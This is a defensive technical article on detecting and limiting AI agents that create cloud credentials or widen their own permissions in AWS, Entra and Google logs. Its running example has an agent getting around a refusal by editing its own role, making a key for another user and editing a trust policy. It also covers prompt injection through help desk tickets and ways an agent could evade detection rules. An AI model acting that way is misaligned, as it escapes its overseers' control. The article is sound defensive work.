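In 2025, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, a separate identity type for agents. A company defines a blueprint for a kind of agent and creates individual agent identities from it. Entra's sign-in logs mark these identities as agents, so an analyst can filter for them without relying on a naming convention. When an agent acts on behalf of a user, the logs can show both the agent and the user.

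The blueprint holds the credentials, rather than each agent. If somebody adds a secret to a blueprint, anyone who has that secret can obtain tokens for the agents created from the blueprint. A team that watches only the individual agents would miss this change.

Google ties each agent identity to one agent deployed on its hosting service, and the audit log shows that agent as the principal. A service account identifies the actor less precisely because several programs can share it.

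Neither type helps if the agent doesn't use it. An agent that uses an ordinary Entra application registration or a Google service account looks like any other program in the logs. A coding assistant that uses the developer's login in Microsoft's or Google's command-line program appears as the developer, as it does in AWS.

Companies that use several clouds have to combine these different marks. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies will need to govern agents across clouds as one environment, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this. AWS says its Continuum security service will also find agents in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, Inside IT reports. That would help a team learn which agents exist, but attributing each request to an agent is harder.

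### When one agent delegates to another

Attribution is even harder when agents delegate work to each other. Suppose deploy-agent can't create keys, but key-agent can. If deploy-agent messages key-agent to ask for a key, and key-agent creates it under its own role, CloudTrail records only key-agent. The message wasn't a request to AWS, so the link between the two exists only in the agents' own logs. Key-agent's software should also use the connection itself to verify who sent the message, for the reason Oswal and Cadeddu give, since any agent can write "from deploy-agent" in the text.

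If deploy-agent instead assumes key-agent's role, AWS records the link in an AssumeRole record, with deploy-agent's session as the caller and key-agent's role as the target. Later requests show only the session under key-agent's role, so the analyst has to trace its temporary key back to the AssumeRole record, and repeat this for every role in the chain. If the chain starts in another company's account, AWS says the log can lead back to the account of the original user. Identifying the person or agent in that account requires the other company's records.

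AWS offers two ways to keep information through a chain of roles. A program can mark session tags as transitive, so they pass to the next role. It can also set a source identity, a label that stays with every later session and that later programs can't change. Both depend on the first program giving the right value. When Google service accounts act as one another, a single audit record can list the identities involved in order.

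When an outside supplier works in a customer's account through AWS's temporary delegated access, AWS adds to the log entry a field, `invokedByDelegate`, that contains the supplier's account number. The customer can see which company acted, but not whether it was an employee or an agent.

When an agent splits its task among several sub-agents, they are often harder to tell apart, because they may all use its session. CloudTrail then shows the same principal whichever sub-agent sent the request. Developers can prevent this by having each sub-agent assume a role separately, under a different session name.

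Even a complete chain of roles shows only how permissions passed between agents, and instructions can take a different path. For example, an agent that reads help desk tickets may have no access to AWS but still copy a planted request into its message to deploy-agent. If deploy-agent then creates a key, the log shows the key as deploy-agent's work and doesn't include the ticket agent, where an investigator would have to start.

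## Detecting new access keys, users and service accounts

An investigation like that starts only after an alert or a review draws attention to the key. Several published rules flag a CreateAccessKey request whenever the caller and the owner of the new key are different identities. People routinely replace their own keys, but creating a key for another identity lets the caller act as that identity, with all of its permissions.

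### Elastic's and Splunk's versions

Elastic and Splunk, which sell systems for searching logs, each publish a version of this rule. Elastic's is the one on detection.fyi, dated 18 September 2026, and Splunk's is *AWS CreateAccessKey*.

| | Elastic | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Request | CreateAccessKey, sent to IAM | CreateAccessKey |
| Outcome | Success | Success |
| Type of caller | Any | IAM user only |
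| Names | Caller and key owner differ | Both names present, and they differ |
| Exempt software | Terraform, Pulumi, Ansible | None |
| Schedule | Every five minutes | Off by default; hourly if switched on |
| Result | High-severity alert | A list for an analyst, with no alert |

The caller-type condition matters most for agents, because a hosted agent works in a role session, which CloudTrail records as `AssumedRole`. Splunk's query discards records of that type, including the deployment agent's, no matter whose key the agent creates. Removing the condition would not help, because the query also looks for the caller's name in a field that only users have.

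Elastic's rule catches the agent because Elastic's software copies CloudTrail's fields into its own standard fields, including `user.name`, before any search runs. According to chemamartinez (2025), a contributor who revised this step, `user.name` holds the role's name when the caller is a role session. The rule then compares deploy-agent with build-user and raises an alert because they differ. Humio's *Parsers and Generated Fields* describes the same arrangement in another log system, so a rule written this way should also work there.

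One reviewer of the Elastic change disagreed with treating roles as users but did not block the change, since Elastic's existing rules depend on this approach. Under this approach, if a company has a role and a user both called "deploy", the role can create a key for the user and the rule will treat the two as one identity.

The exemptions are a bigger gap. The current version of the rule ignores any request whose user-agent string contains the name Terraform, Pulumi or Ansible. These tools set up cloud resources from written instructions and create keys as part of ordinary work. Elastic's December 2025 listing shows the rule with no exemptions and only medium severity. Coding agents often write and run Terraform files, so an agent can escape the rule without trying to. An agent trying to hide could add "terraform" to its user-agent string.

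### Four test cases

The table shows whether each version flags four ways of creating a key.

| Case | Elastic | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes a second key for itself | No | No |
| A user makes a key for an administrator | Yes, unless it uses an exempt tool | Yes, if someone runs the query |
| An agent in a role session makes a key for a user | Yes, unless it uses an exempt tool | No |
| A rotation job makes a key for a user | Yes, unless it uses an exempt tool | Only if the job runs as a user |

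Both versions are designed to ignore keys that users create for themselves. AWS's *CreateAccessKey* explains that IAM identifies the user from the signing key if the request omits the username, so there may be no name to compare. But a second key is useful to anyone who has obtained the first, because it keeps working after the company revokes the one it knows about.

Elastic's newer rule, *AWS IAM User Self-Created Access Key Subsequently Used* (2026), covers part of this gap. It raises an alert when a user's existing key is used to create another key for the same user and the new key signs a request within an hour. Requiring the new key to be used filters out keys that somebody created during a rotation and then abandoned. The rule still raises an alert when an engineer replaces a key and tests it immediately, and it misses an agent that stores a new key for a release the following week.

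In the second case, both versions find the event, but neither checks what the new key can do, as Splunk acknowledges in its description. A key for an administrator therefore gets the same severity as a key for a test user with no permissions. A team can fix this by keeping a list of administrators and raising the severity when the key's owner is on it. It can also run a standing check, described in Datadog's *AWS IAM user can create access keys for an IAM user*, that finds users who can create keys for an administrator, whether or not they have ever done so.

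The agent and the rotation job are the hardest to tell apart. A rotation job is a program that replaces old keys on a schedule. If it runs under a role, its record has the same form as the agent's. Elastic's instructions for analysts list credential rotation and account set-up as common harmless causes of the alert, and advise confirming that the caller has authority to create keys for that user. The rule has no information about authority, so an analyst has to check each time.

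The obvious remedy is to exempt the rotation job's role. Elastic's *AWS IAM Sensitive Operations via Lambda Execution Role* recommends this kind of exemption for programs on Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs without a dedicated server. That rule flags Lambda programs that create users, roles or keys, or change permissions, so a rotation job there could trigger two alerts for one key. Exempting a role is safe only if nothing else uses it, because an agent that can assume the role also gets the exemption.

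In companies that follow AWS's advice and use roles for everything, Elastic's rule amounts to an alert on every new key made without an exempt tool, because roles can't own keys and comparing names therefore filters out very little. These alerts can still be useful, since such a company should need few keys, but they don't help in deciding which keys are legitimate.

A related rule on detection.fyi flags sensitive identity changes by callers with temporary credentials, on the weaker premise that legitimate users and programs rarely make such changes that way. Where everyone works under roles, all legitimate changes use temporary credentials, so the rule would mostly flag routine administration.

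*AWS IAM Backdoor Users Keys* (faloker, 2020) uses a third version of the name comparison, which handles role sessions differently. The rule is written in Sigma, a shared format that teams convert for their own search systems. It ignores an event if the caller's full identifier contains the key owner's name. The hosted agent's identifier ends in `deploy-agent/release-52` and doesn't contain "build-user", so the rule raises an alert.

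The identifier also includes the session name, which causes misses. Suppose Maria still has an IAM user called "maria" from before the company moved to roles. Her assistant, in the session `DeveloperRole/maria`, creates a key for that old user. The Sigma rule finds "maria" in the identifier and drops the event as if the user had created its own key. Elastic's rule would compare "DeveloperRole" with "maria" and raise an alert. A program that chooses its own session name could cause the same miss on purpose.

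Splunk also has *ASL AWS Create Access Key*, a version for logs collected through Amazon Security Lake. It lists every CreateAccessKey event by caller and leaves out the key's owner. It is described as detecting keys that one user creates for another, but it doesn't compare the caller with the owner. The results would include the agent's request that the main query misses, along with all the keys that users created for themselves, so an analyst would have to open the original record to see whose key it was.

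### Other events that create credentials

An agent that can't create an access key may be able to create something equivalent, and a rule for CreateAccessKey alone won't notice.

| New credential or identity | What to search for | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| AWS user | CreateUser | Nothing until it has a credential and permissions |
| AWS console password | CreateLoginProfile, UpdateLoginProfile | Sign-in through a browser, even after someone replaces the user's keys |
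| AWS service-specific credential, including long-term Bedrock API keys | CreateServiceSpecificCredential | Access to a particular AWS service |
| Roles Anywhere profile | CreateProfile | Access to AWS roles from outside AWS, using certificates |
| Google service account key | New keys in the Admin Activity log | Requests as the service account |
| Google API key | New API keys in the Admin Activity log | Calls to the Google services that accept such keys |
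| Entra application secret | Changes to an application's credentials in the Entra audit log | Sign-in as the application |

The AWS entries are event names that a search can match exactly. Google and Microsoft label their operations differently, and the simplest way to get the exact label is to create a test credential and copy the name from its record. Comparing the caller with the owner is of little use in these two systems, because a service account key or an application secret nearly always belongs to a different identity from the person or agent that creates it.

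UpdateLoginProfile needs as much attention as CreateLoginProfile. According to detection.fyi, a caller can use it to reset another user's password and take over the account without creating anything new. An agent has little use for a browser login, but an attacker who controls the agent might want one.

Roles Anywhere is easy to overlook because it involves no AWS key. It lets a program outside AWS take on a role by presenting a certificate from an authority the account trusts (a "trust anchor"). An intruder who registers their own authority and links it to a powerful role through a profile can issue themselves new certificates indefinitely, even after every access key in the account is replaced. Registering a trust anchor should therefore trigger its own alert.

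Amazon Bedrock gives AWS customers access to language models, and a program can call it with an API key instead of signing requests. According to Elastic's *AWS IAM Credentials Added to a Bedrock API Key Phantom User*, when someone creates a long-term Bedrock key in the web console, AWS also creates an IAM user whose name starts with `BedrockAPIKey-`. The log then contains a CreateUser event and a CreateServiceSpecificCredential event for that user.

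This "phantom user" has more permissions than a program needs to call a model. Its standard policy also lets it delete custom models and guardrails (filters on what a model may receive or produce) and look up information about identities, networks and encryption keys. If an agent then calls CreateAccessKey for the phantom user, it gets an ordinary AWS key with those permissions, and that key still works after someone revokes the Bedrock key. Elastic knows of no legitimate process that does this and expects almost no false alarms. The general rule would usually catch the same event, but an alert from the specific rule leaves much less doubt about what happened.

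New users are more ambiguous, because their significance depends on what happens to them next. AWS's *How do I investigate unauthorized IAM user or access key creation* recommends searching for four follow-up events: AttachUserPolicy, PutUserPolicy, AddUserToGroup and CreateLoginProfile. The first three give the user permissions, and the last gives it a password. A rule triggered by one of these events would produce fewer alerts than one triggered by every CreateUser, but the alerts would come later.

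Some rules try to reduce noise by reporting only new behaviour. Elastic's *AWS IAM Create User via Assumed Role on EC2 Instance* does this for programs running on AWS's rented servers. This approach suits programs whose behaviour stays the same for months. An agent's behaviour varies with its instructions, and if an engineer once asked it to create a user, a rule based on history may treat the next user it creates as normal.

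### A rule for agents

All these rules check only the form of a request, which can be identical for an approved key and an unapproved one. A better rule for agents would compare each event with information about approval, which the company has to supply. The version below first checks the caller against a list of identities that may create credentials, then looks for an approved ticket, and then monitors how the new credential is used.

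```
CREATORS = {
  "key-rotation": [CreateAccessKey],
  "onboarding":   [CreateUser, CreateLoginProfile]
}

for each successful creation event E:
    reasons = empty list

    # Step 1: may this identity create this credential?
    if E.caller has no entry in CREATORS
       or E.action is not in that entry:
        add "caller not on the list" to reasons

    # Step 2: did a person approve it?
    T = approved ticket that names E.caller, E.action
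        and E.target, and was open at E.eventTime
    if there is no T:
        add "no approved ticket" to reasons

    if reasons is not empty:
        raise alert with E and reasons

    # Step 3: where does the credential first appear?
    if E created a usable credential:
        wait for U, the first request made with it
        if there is no T
           or U's address or service is not one T expects:
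            raise alert "unexpected first use" with U
```

`E.caller` is the name of the role or user, without the session name, because a program can choose its own session name. `E.target` is the identity that receives the credential. For an access key, the rule uses the key's identifier to detect its first use.

In the deployment example, deploy-agent makes a CreateAccessKey request for build-user at 09:17:45. Deploy-agent isn't on the list, so the first step adds a reason to the alert. The company's ticket for release 52 covers an update of the shop's servers but doesn't mention a key, so the second step adds another. The analyst gets one alert with both reasons and the identifier `AKIAEXAMPLE2`. Unlike Elastic's alert for the same event, it shows whether deploy-agent had authority to create the key, which the analyst would otherwise have to research.

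The third step takes effect a week later, when the agent uses the stored key for release 53. The key has no ticket, so any use of it raises a second alert. A rule that covered only the first hour, like the one for self-made keys, would have missed this use. If someone had deactivated the key after the first alert, it would no longer have worked.

The third step can miss the key's first use. If the agent uses the key only to read the settings file, CloudTrail doesn't log the read by default because it is a data event. IAM separately keeps the date of a key's last use and the service involved, so a daily check of new keys would fill most of this gap. AWS warns that deleting the key also deletes this history, so an investigator should record it first.

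The source address is not always informative either. Elastic's *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key First Seen from Source IP* flags a long-lived key the first time it is used from a new address, which helps if someone steals the key and uses it elsewhere. In the example, the hosted agent would probably use the key from the same address as before, so the address adds nothing. The third step works here because the key has no ticket.

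Of the four test cases, only the rotation job would pass without an alert. It is on the list, and a standing ticket can record the approved schedule, the users whose keys the job replaces and the programs that will use the new keys. If the job creates a key for an administrator outside that schedule, the ticket doesn't match, and the rule raises an alert even though the job is on the list. Exempting the job's role from the rule would have hidden that event.

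The approach depends on accurate tickets that agents can't approve. An agent with broad access to the ticket system could write its own approval, so the rule has to verify that a person approved the ticket. An open ticket isn't enough, because an attacker can plant instructions for an agent in a help desk request, which would then appear to justify the key. The rule also raises a false alert when an authorized engineer tells the agent in a chat to create a key but doesn't approve a ticket.

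A company can reduce this mismatch by making the ticket the only way to get a key. AWS's *Identity and Access Management (IAM)* describes such a process in AWS Managed Services, where AWS runs a customer's accounts. A customer who wants an access key submits a change request, AWS has to approve it, and an automated process then creates the key. Any key without a matching request is therefore suspicious. But the expected duration is 60 minutes, which is a long wait for an agent in the middle of a release.

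If the list includes a developer role such as DeveloperRole, Maria's coding assistant passes the first step whenever it uses her credentials. It is safer to list only roles that a single program can assume, and to have developers request keys through that program.

### When to ban key creation

An alert arrives only after the credential exists, so an agent following planted instructions could send the key to an attacker before an analyst sees the alert. If an account has no good reason to create keys, blocking the request makes more sense than relying on an alert.

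AWS recommends service control policies that restrict the creation of users and access keys to approved principals. A broader version that also covers passwords and service-specific credentials might contain this statement:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "iam:CreateUser",
    "iam:CreateAccessKey",
    "iam:CreateLoginProfile",
    "iam:UpdateLoginProfile",
    "iam:CreateServiceSpecificCredential"
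  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/key-rotation"
    }
  }
}
```

The condition makes the "deny" apply to every principal except the key-rotation role. Deploy-agent's request for a key would fail, and the agent couldn't restore the permission by editing its own role, because an explicit "deny" overrides any "allow" and the policy is outside the account. A "deny" in the role's own policy would be much weaker, since deploy-agent can rewrite that policy. Service control policies don't apply to a company's central management account, which is another reason to keep agents out of it.

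An agent could get around the ban through its exception for the key-rotation role. If the agent can rewrite that role's trust policy, it could let itself assume the role and then create keys. The company therefore also has to detect and prevent changes to the role that would widen an agent's permissions.

The ban would also stop some legitimate work. Engineers could no longer replace their own keys, and Terraform files that create users would fail. Some older programs, and some suppliers' products that run outside AWS, accept only a long-lived key, so they would need the rotation role to supply one. The ban would probably prevent developers from making long-term Bedrock keys in the console, because AWS has to create a user for each. The most serious problem would arise if the rotation job broke on the day a key leaked, because nobody could issue a replacement. A company therefore needs a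 second exempt role for a few administrators and an alert whenever someone uses it.

For these reasons, a full ban suits accounts built around roles or set aside for agents better than an old account with dozens of users. An older account can start with bans that interfere with no known process, such as Elastic's suggestion to deny new access keys and passwords for users whose names start with `BedrockAPIKey-`. In its instructions for the general rule, detection.fyi also suggests temporarily removing the permission to create keys from all non-administrative roles while a team investigates an incident.

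A new role can give an agent lasting access without any key. A ban on CreateRole would be less practical, though, because companies create roles constantly, often one for each new program, and AWS recommends roles in place of keys. An alert with a ticket check is usually the better choice for this event.

A company that bans key creation also needs a separate rule that looks for `AccessDenied` on the banned actions. Elastic's rule and Splunk's main query both require a successful request, so neither would report an agent that tries to create a key and fails. These refusals deserve prompt review, because an agent that can't create a new key may search for an old one, and the ban doesn't stop it from using one it finds.

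## Detecting changes that widen permissions

The ban on new keys works only while deploy-agent can't use the key-rotation role. An agent can get access to that role, or gain other unintended permissions, without creating a credential. It can change the policies on its own identity or gain the use of an identity with more permissions.

In 2018, the penetration-testing company Rhino Security Labs published the best-known catalogue of such methods, *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*, which lists 21 of them. Splunk's set of CloudTrail searches, also titled *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*, builds on that list. The most thorough successor is pathfinding.cloud, a public library that had 65 methods when Datadog Security Labs announced it in *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025). Each entry gives the permissions a caller needs and the other conditions the method requires.

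### Four classes of change

Datadog divides the methods in its library into five types by how an attacker gains access. Grouping them by what changes in the account is more convenient for someone searching a log.

| Class | CloudTrail events | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one's own policy | PutRolePolicy, AttachRolePolicy and their user and group versions; CreatePolicyVersion, SetDefaultPolicyVersion | The caller with the identity that gains permissions, and the new policy with the old |
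| Changing who may assume a stronger role | UpdateAssumeRolePolicy | The principals in the new trust policy with those in the old |
| Joining a stronger group | AddUserToGroup | The user's permissions with the group's |
| Having a service run code under a stronger role | CreateFunction, UpdateFunctionCode, RunInstances, CreateStack and others | The caller's permissions with those of the role the service uses |

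Edits to an agent's own policy are easiest to recognize when the request is PutRolePolicy. The record contains the role's name and the full text of the new policy, so a rule can check whether that role matches the one in the caller's `arn`. An AttachRolePolicy record has only the identifier of an existing policy, not its text, so the rule has to look up what the policy allows.

CreatePolicyVersion is harder because its record names the policy but not the roles that use it. All of those roles, possibly dozens, gain the new permissions, so the rule needs a list of them to check whether the caller is among them. Rhino points out that a caller can make the new version the default in the same request, which puts it into effect immediately. A rule that relies on a separate SetDefaultPolicyVersion event would miss this. SetDefaultPolicyVersion should still have its own alert because it can restore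 an old version with broad permissions, and its record gives the version's number but not its permissions.

Deletions can widen permissions too. If an agent removes a policy that contains an explicit "deny", the actions that the "deny" blocked may become possible.

The second class leaves the agent's own policies unchanged. Suppose deploy-agent edits the key-rotation role's trust policy during a later release:

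```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/deploy-agent/release-54"
  },
  "eventName": "UpdateAssumeRolePolicy",
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleName": "key-rotation",
    "policyDocument": "{\"Statement\":[{\"Effect\":\"Allow\",
      \"Principal\":{\"Service\":\"lambda.amazonaws.com\",
      \"AWS\":\"arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/deploy-agent\"},
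      \"Action\":\"sts:AssumeRole\"}]}"
  }
}
```

The record contains the complete new trust policy but not the old one, so the rule has to compare it with a saved copy or the previous record for the same role. In this case, the only addition is deploy-agent, which is also the caller. The rule should always raise an alert when a principal adds itself to a stronger role's trust policy, or when the added principal belongs to an unknown account. If deploy-agent then uses its new access, an AssumeRole record for key-rotation follows.

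AddUserToGroup has the shortest record of the four, with only a user's name and a group's name. Groups contain only users, so a hosted agent that works under a role can't join one, but it can add build-user, whose key it made in release 52. A rule that looks for callers adding themselves would miss this, because the caller is deploy-agent and the new member is build-user. To catch it, the analyst has to know that the agent holds build-user's key.

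The fourth class depends on a permission called `iam:PassRole`. A program on Lambda or on a rented server runs under a role, and whoever sets up the program must have permission to pass that role to the service. AWS explains that passing a role is not a request in itself and creates no CloudTrail event, so the evidence is in the record of the request that created or changed the program. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* shows that the record for a new Lambda function has a `role` field. Lambda's event names can include a date, such as `CreateFunction20150331`, so a search for the plain name may return nothing.

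According to Security Risk Advisors, a consultancy, AWS has no official list of the requests that pass a role. Any rule for detecting these requests therefore covers only the services its author thought of. The set of such requests also keeps growing. For example, Datadog's library already includes a method that uses AgentCore's code interpreters, the environments where hosted agents run the code they write.

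An UpdateFunctionCode request replaces the code in a function that already has a role. The request doesn't pass a role, and its record identifies only the function. Datadog uses this request to show how many conditions an escalation method can have. It widens the caller's permissions only if the function already exists, runs under a role with permissions the caller lacks, and is started after the change.

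Deploy-agent replaces function code in every release, so an alert on every UpdateFunctionCode call would be useless. A better rule would list the roles under which the agent may run code and report any function whose role is not on the list.

Google Cloud's Admin Activity record of a change to a project's access policy lists the grants added and removed, so a detection rule doesn't have to compare the new policy with the old one. Google's nearest equivalent to passing a role is the permission to act as a service account. Microsoft's Entra audit log also records additions to groups and directory roles.

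### Comparing permissions before and after

An event name shows that a policy has changed but not how much the change matters. One way to judge it is to subtract the old permissions from the new:

```
Added = After − Before
Alert if Added contains a permission that can grant more permissions
```

The permissions in the second line include writing policies, editing trust policies, adding users to groups, creating keys for others and passing roles. Suppose the company has finally removed deploy-agent's old right to manage IAM, and an engineer then makes two changes to its role:

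```
Before         = { update shop servers }
After change 1 = { update shop servers, read release-config }
After change 2 = { update shop servers, read release-config,
                   create functions, pass any role }

Added by 1     = { read release-config }             no alert
Added by 2     = { create functions, pass any role }  alert
```

The first change lets the agent read one bucket. The second lets it start a function under any role that Lambda can use, including an administrator's.

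This method misses dangerous permissions that a principal already had. In the original deployment example, deploy-agent could already rewrite its own role when it added permission to read the settings file, so the difference contains only the read permission. A rule based on the difference alone would rate the edit as minor. The rule should therefore always report a principal that edits its own policy, however little the edit adds.

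Calculating the difference takes more than comparing the text of two policies. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which both versions allow a user to start and stop servers. The old version applies only to servers tagged with that user's name. The new one drops this condition, so the user can start and stop everyone's servers even though the list of actions is the same.

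To handle such cases, IAM Access Analyzer, the tool in that example, translates policies into logical statements and uses a solver to determine whether the new version allows anything the reference version doesn't, according to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*. The check also fails in the rare cases where the solver can't decide. A pass is strong evidence that the new policy adds no access, but after a failure a person has to read the policy. AWS charges for each check.

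AWS also suggests a way to check only for dangerous permissions. The security team writes a reference policy that allows nearly everything but denies, for example, passing any of the company's sensitive roles. A developer's policy then fails only if it allows something the reference policy denies. This check tests the whole new policy rather than just the changes, so the policy fails even if its previous version already allowed the denied action.

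In AWS's demonstration, the checks run when a developer proposes a change to the code that defines the account, and a failure appears as a comment on the proposal. If an agent makes its changes through such proposals, the same checks run before the changes take effect. If the agent calls PutRolePolicy directly, a program can run the same check on the new policy text in the log record, but by then the agent already has the permission.

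The solver analyzes only the policies it receives, so it would detect that a role is now allowed to assume another one, but not what the second role can do.

### Checking whether an administrator is reachable

A team can find out what a chain of roles leads to by treating its identities as a graph. Each identity is a point, and a link runs from A to B if A can act as B, for example by assuming B's role, creating a key for B, editing B's trust policy or running code under B's role. The team should get an alert when a change creates a path to an administrator from an identity that had no such path before.

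Take docs-agent, which maintains the shop's help pages. It has a general permission to assume roles, but no useful role trusts it. A separate role, build-role, may assume admin-role, because an engineer once found that convenient for repairs. Then somebody adds docs-agent to build-role's trust policy so that it can publish its pages during a build:

```
Links before:  build-role -> admin-role
Links after:   docs-agent -> build-role
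               build-role -> admin-role

Reachable from docs-agent before:  nothing
Reachable from docs-agent after:   build-role, admin-role
```

Docs-agent's own policies haven't changed, so comparing them shows no difference. Comparing the two trust policies shows one new name, which looks reasonable because the agent does take part in builds. Only the graph search shows that an agent for help pages can now become an administrator in two steps.

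A graph can also expose dangerous permissions that have existed for years. Datadog's *AWS IAM role without administrative access has a direct privilege-escalation path* is a standing rule that detects ordinary roles with a direct path to an administrator. Prowler's *Attack Paths*, part of a security scanner, uses a graph to find chains that separate checks can't detect. In its original state, deploy-agent can already write any policy into its own role, so the graph should mark it as an administrator even without a chain.

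The results depend on which links the graph includes. Of the 65 methods in Datadog's library, 27 went undetected by every open-source tool its researchers evaluated. A later comparison, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, reports coverage between 7% and 93% for five scanners. The upper figure is weak evidence about tools in general, because 44% of the methods came from the catalogue of cloud-audit, one of the tools tested. Of the 32 methods from elsewhere, Prowler found the most, Cloudsplaining found 63% and PMapper found 44%. Datadog Security Labs has since published more than 100 practice set-ups, most of them covering privilege escalation, which a team can use to test its own rules.

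A permission graph can also include too many links. A permission to pass roles can't be used to escalate privileges if no highly privileged role trusts the service, and a graph that ignores this will show paths that nobody can follow. Security Risk Advisors' *Pruning Garden Paths in AWS with Neph* describes a tool whose designers deliberately leave out weak links and expect an analyst to investigate and extend the graph. That seems sensible for a yearly assessment, but an automatic alert needs stricter conditions because no analyst chooses which paths to look at.

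Searches for privilege escalation paths shouldn't be limited to paths that lead to administrators. Datadog points out that a path between two ordinary roles matters if the second can read sensitive data. A company can mark such roles, for instance those with access to customer records or the log archive, and search for paths to them too.

Privilege escalation is harder to detect when an account has several agents. Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) argue in *SkyEye* that some paths exist only when principals combine their permissions, and that tools which examine each principal separately miss them. For example, one agent may be able to replace a function's code while another can start the function. Neither has a complete path alone, but if they exchange messages, an instruction planted in one could cause both steps. It is therefore safer to search for paths from the pair as if they were a single identity.

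Comparing a changed policy with its earlier version requires only the change event and the earlier policy, so it can support alerts within minutes. A reachability search needs a current inventory of every identity in the account, so many teams will run it less often. But a change to a trust policy justifies an immediate search, because the access it adds depends almost entirely on the role it lets identities assume.

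### A refusal followed by a grant

A rule can also search directly for the sequence in the original deployment example, in which a refusal, a policy edit and a successful retry followed one another:

```
for each refused request D:
    find a policy change C, up to 30 minutes after D,
        that allows D.caller to do what AWS refused
    find a later request R that repeats D and succeeds

    if C exists:
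        raise alert with D, C and R (if found)
        note whether C.caller is also D.caller
```

`D.caller` and `C.caller` are role or user names, as in the rule for new keys. For the settings file, the rule works only if the company logs data events. The rule also has to identify the permission that the refused request lacked, and requests and permissions can have different names. For instance, listing the files in a bucket is a ListObjects request but requires the `s3:ListBucket` permission. Tenable, a security company, lists matching requests to permissions as one of the difficulties with its tool for explaining refusals from CloudTrail records. The `errorMessage` field often includes the name of the missing permission, and the rule should use it when it does.

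A bigger difficulty is that AWS now distributes a tool that produces the same sequence legitimately. IAM Policy Autopilot, which AWS (2025) announced on 30 November 2025, is a free program that writes policies by analysing an application's code. Developers can run it from the command line or connect it to a coding assistant as an MCP server. When AWS refuses a request during testing, the assistant can pass the error to the tool, which identifies the missing permission and proposes a fix. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot*, the tool changes the permissions after the user reviews and approves the proposal.

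Usuda (2026), in *Got AccessDenied during validation?*, describes testing an AgentCore application whose execution role lacked a permission. Usuda pasted the error into the tool in CloudShell, AWS's browser-based terminal. The tool displayed the role, the refused action and the proposed permission, and asked whether to apply the fix. After Usuda typed "y", it wrote a new policy into the role. The next run failed on a second missing permission, which Usuda fixed the same way, and the third run succeeded. A rule that flags a refusal followed by a grant as suspicious would have flagged this routine test twice.

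The identity that made the change is the best evidence for distinguishing such a case from an agent working around a refusal. In Usuda's test, AWS refused the application's role, and the edit to that role came from a person's login. In the deployment example, deploy-agent both received the refusal and made the change. A grant from a separate login doesn't prove that a person approved it, but it shows that the refused agent couldn't, or at least didn't, grant itself the permission. This evidence isn't available on Maria's laptop, where her assistant's refused request and her own approved fix may come from the same session.

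The PutRolePolicy record includes the policy's name, which the tool sets to `IamPolicyAutopilot-` followed by the role's name. This is a weaker clue, because any agent that can write a policy can use the same name.

How a fix was applied matters more than its name. AWS's instructions for the command-line version list a `--yes` option that applies the change without asking for confirmation. An assistant with a shell can add this option, and CloudTrail would record the same kind of policy edit either way. The MCP version is stricter. According to NewReleases' *github awslabs/iam-policy-autopilot 0.2.2*, a copy of the release notes, its repair function now fails if the assistant's software cannot ask the user for confirmation. The software returns the answer as true or false, so the tool relies on it to have asked a person.

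CloudTrail doesn't record the question or the answer, so an investigator needs the assistant's transcript or, better, an approved ticket that names the role and the permission.

It also helps to check how much access a change grants, because both of Usuda's fixes added only the action that AWS had refused. If AWS refuses a request to read one file and the next policy allows the agent to manage users, the change is unlikely to be a repair. But an approved policy can also be broad. AWS says IAM Policy Autopilot puts working applications ahead of minimal permissions when it generates a policy from code, and AWS's own example allows a function to write to every bucket. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026), the tool has accepted Terraform plans since August 2026 and names specific resources when possible if developers provide one.

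Approval doesn't guarantee careful review, either. Usuda recommends saving the repair command as a shortcut and pasting in each error instead of working out the missing permission by hand. That is reasonable in a test account. In an account with customer data, an engineer who approves every prompt this way has formally authorized the permissions, so an analyst should close the alert as authorized. The role may still end up with more access than it needs.

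A company can separate the two cases in advance by giving the agent's role no permission to edit policies. The agent could still analyse the error and suggest a fix, which an engineer would apply under a different role. Any successful edit by the agent would then be a violation, and reviewers wouldn't need to interpret the sequence.

### Limits that hold after a bad grant

Permission boundaries and service control policies reduce the damage when an agent widens its role anyway. The agent's effective permissions are the overlap of its grants and these limits:

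```
Grants        = { update shop servers, read release-config,
                  create keys, pass any role }
Boundary      = { update shop servers, read release-config,
                  create keys }
Organization  = { everything except creating keys }

Effective     = { update shop servers, read release-config }
```

The boundary blocks passing roles, and the organization's policy blocks creating keys. If deploy-agent now wrote itself a policy that allowed every action on every resource, its effective permissions would grow only to what both limits allow, so it still couldn't create a key or pass a role.

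Such an edit should still cause an alert. It shows that somebody or something tried to gain full access, and the excess permissions would take effect if anyone later loosened the limits. A useful alert includes both what the new policy grants and what the agent can actually do with it.

A boundary has to survive the agent it restricts. haitmg.pl lists four requests that can remove or replace one: DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary, PutRolePermissionsBoundary and the two equivalents for users. They are easy to overlook in a search for new policies, because they grant nothing themselves. If a company keeps its agents' roles under a common path such as `/agents/`, a service control policy can block these requests for all of them, along with edits to trust policies:

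```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary",
    "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary",
    "iam:DeleteUserPermissionsBoundary",
    "iam:PutUserPermissionsBoundary",
    "iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/agents/*"
    }
  }
}
```

A boundary also applies only to the identity it is attached to. If deploy-agent assumes another role or runs a function under one, that role's boundary applies instead, and many roles have none. Limits on the agent's own role therefore stop the first class of change much better than the second and fourth. Service control policies cover every role in the accounts they apply to, so they still work after the agent switches roles.

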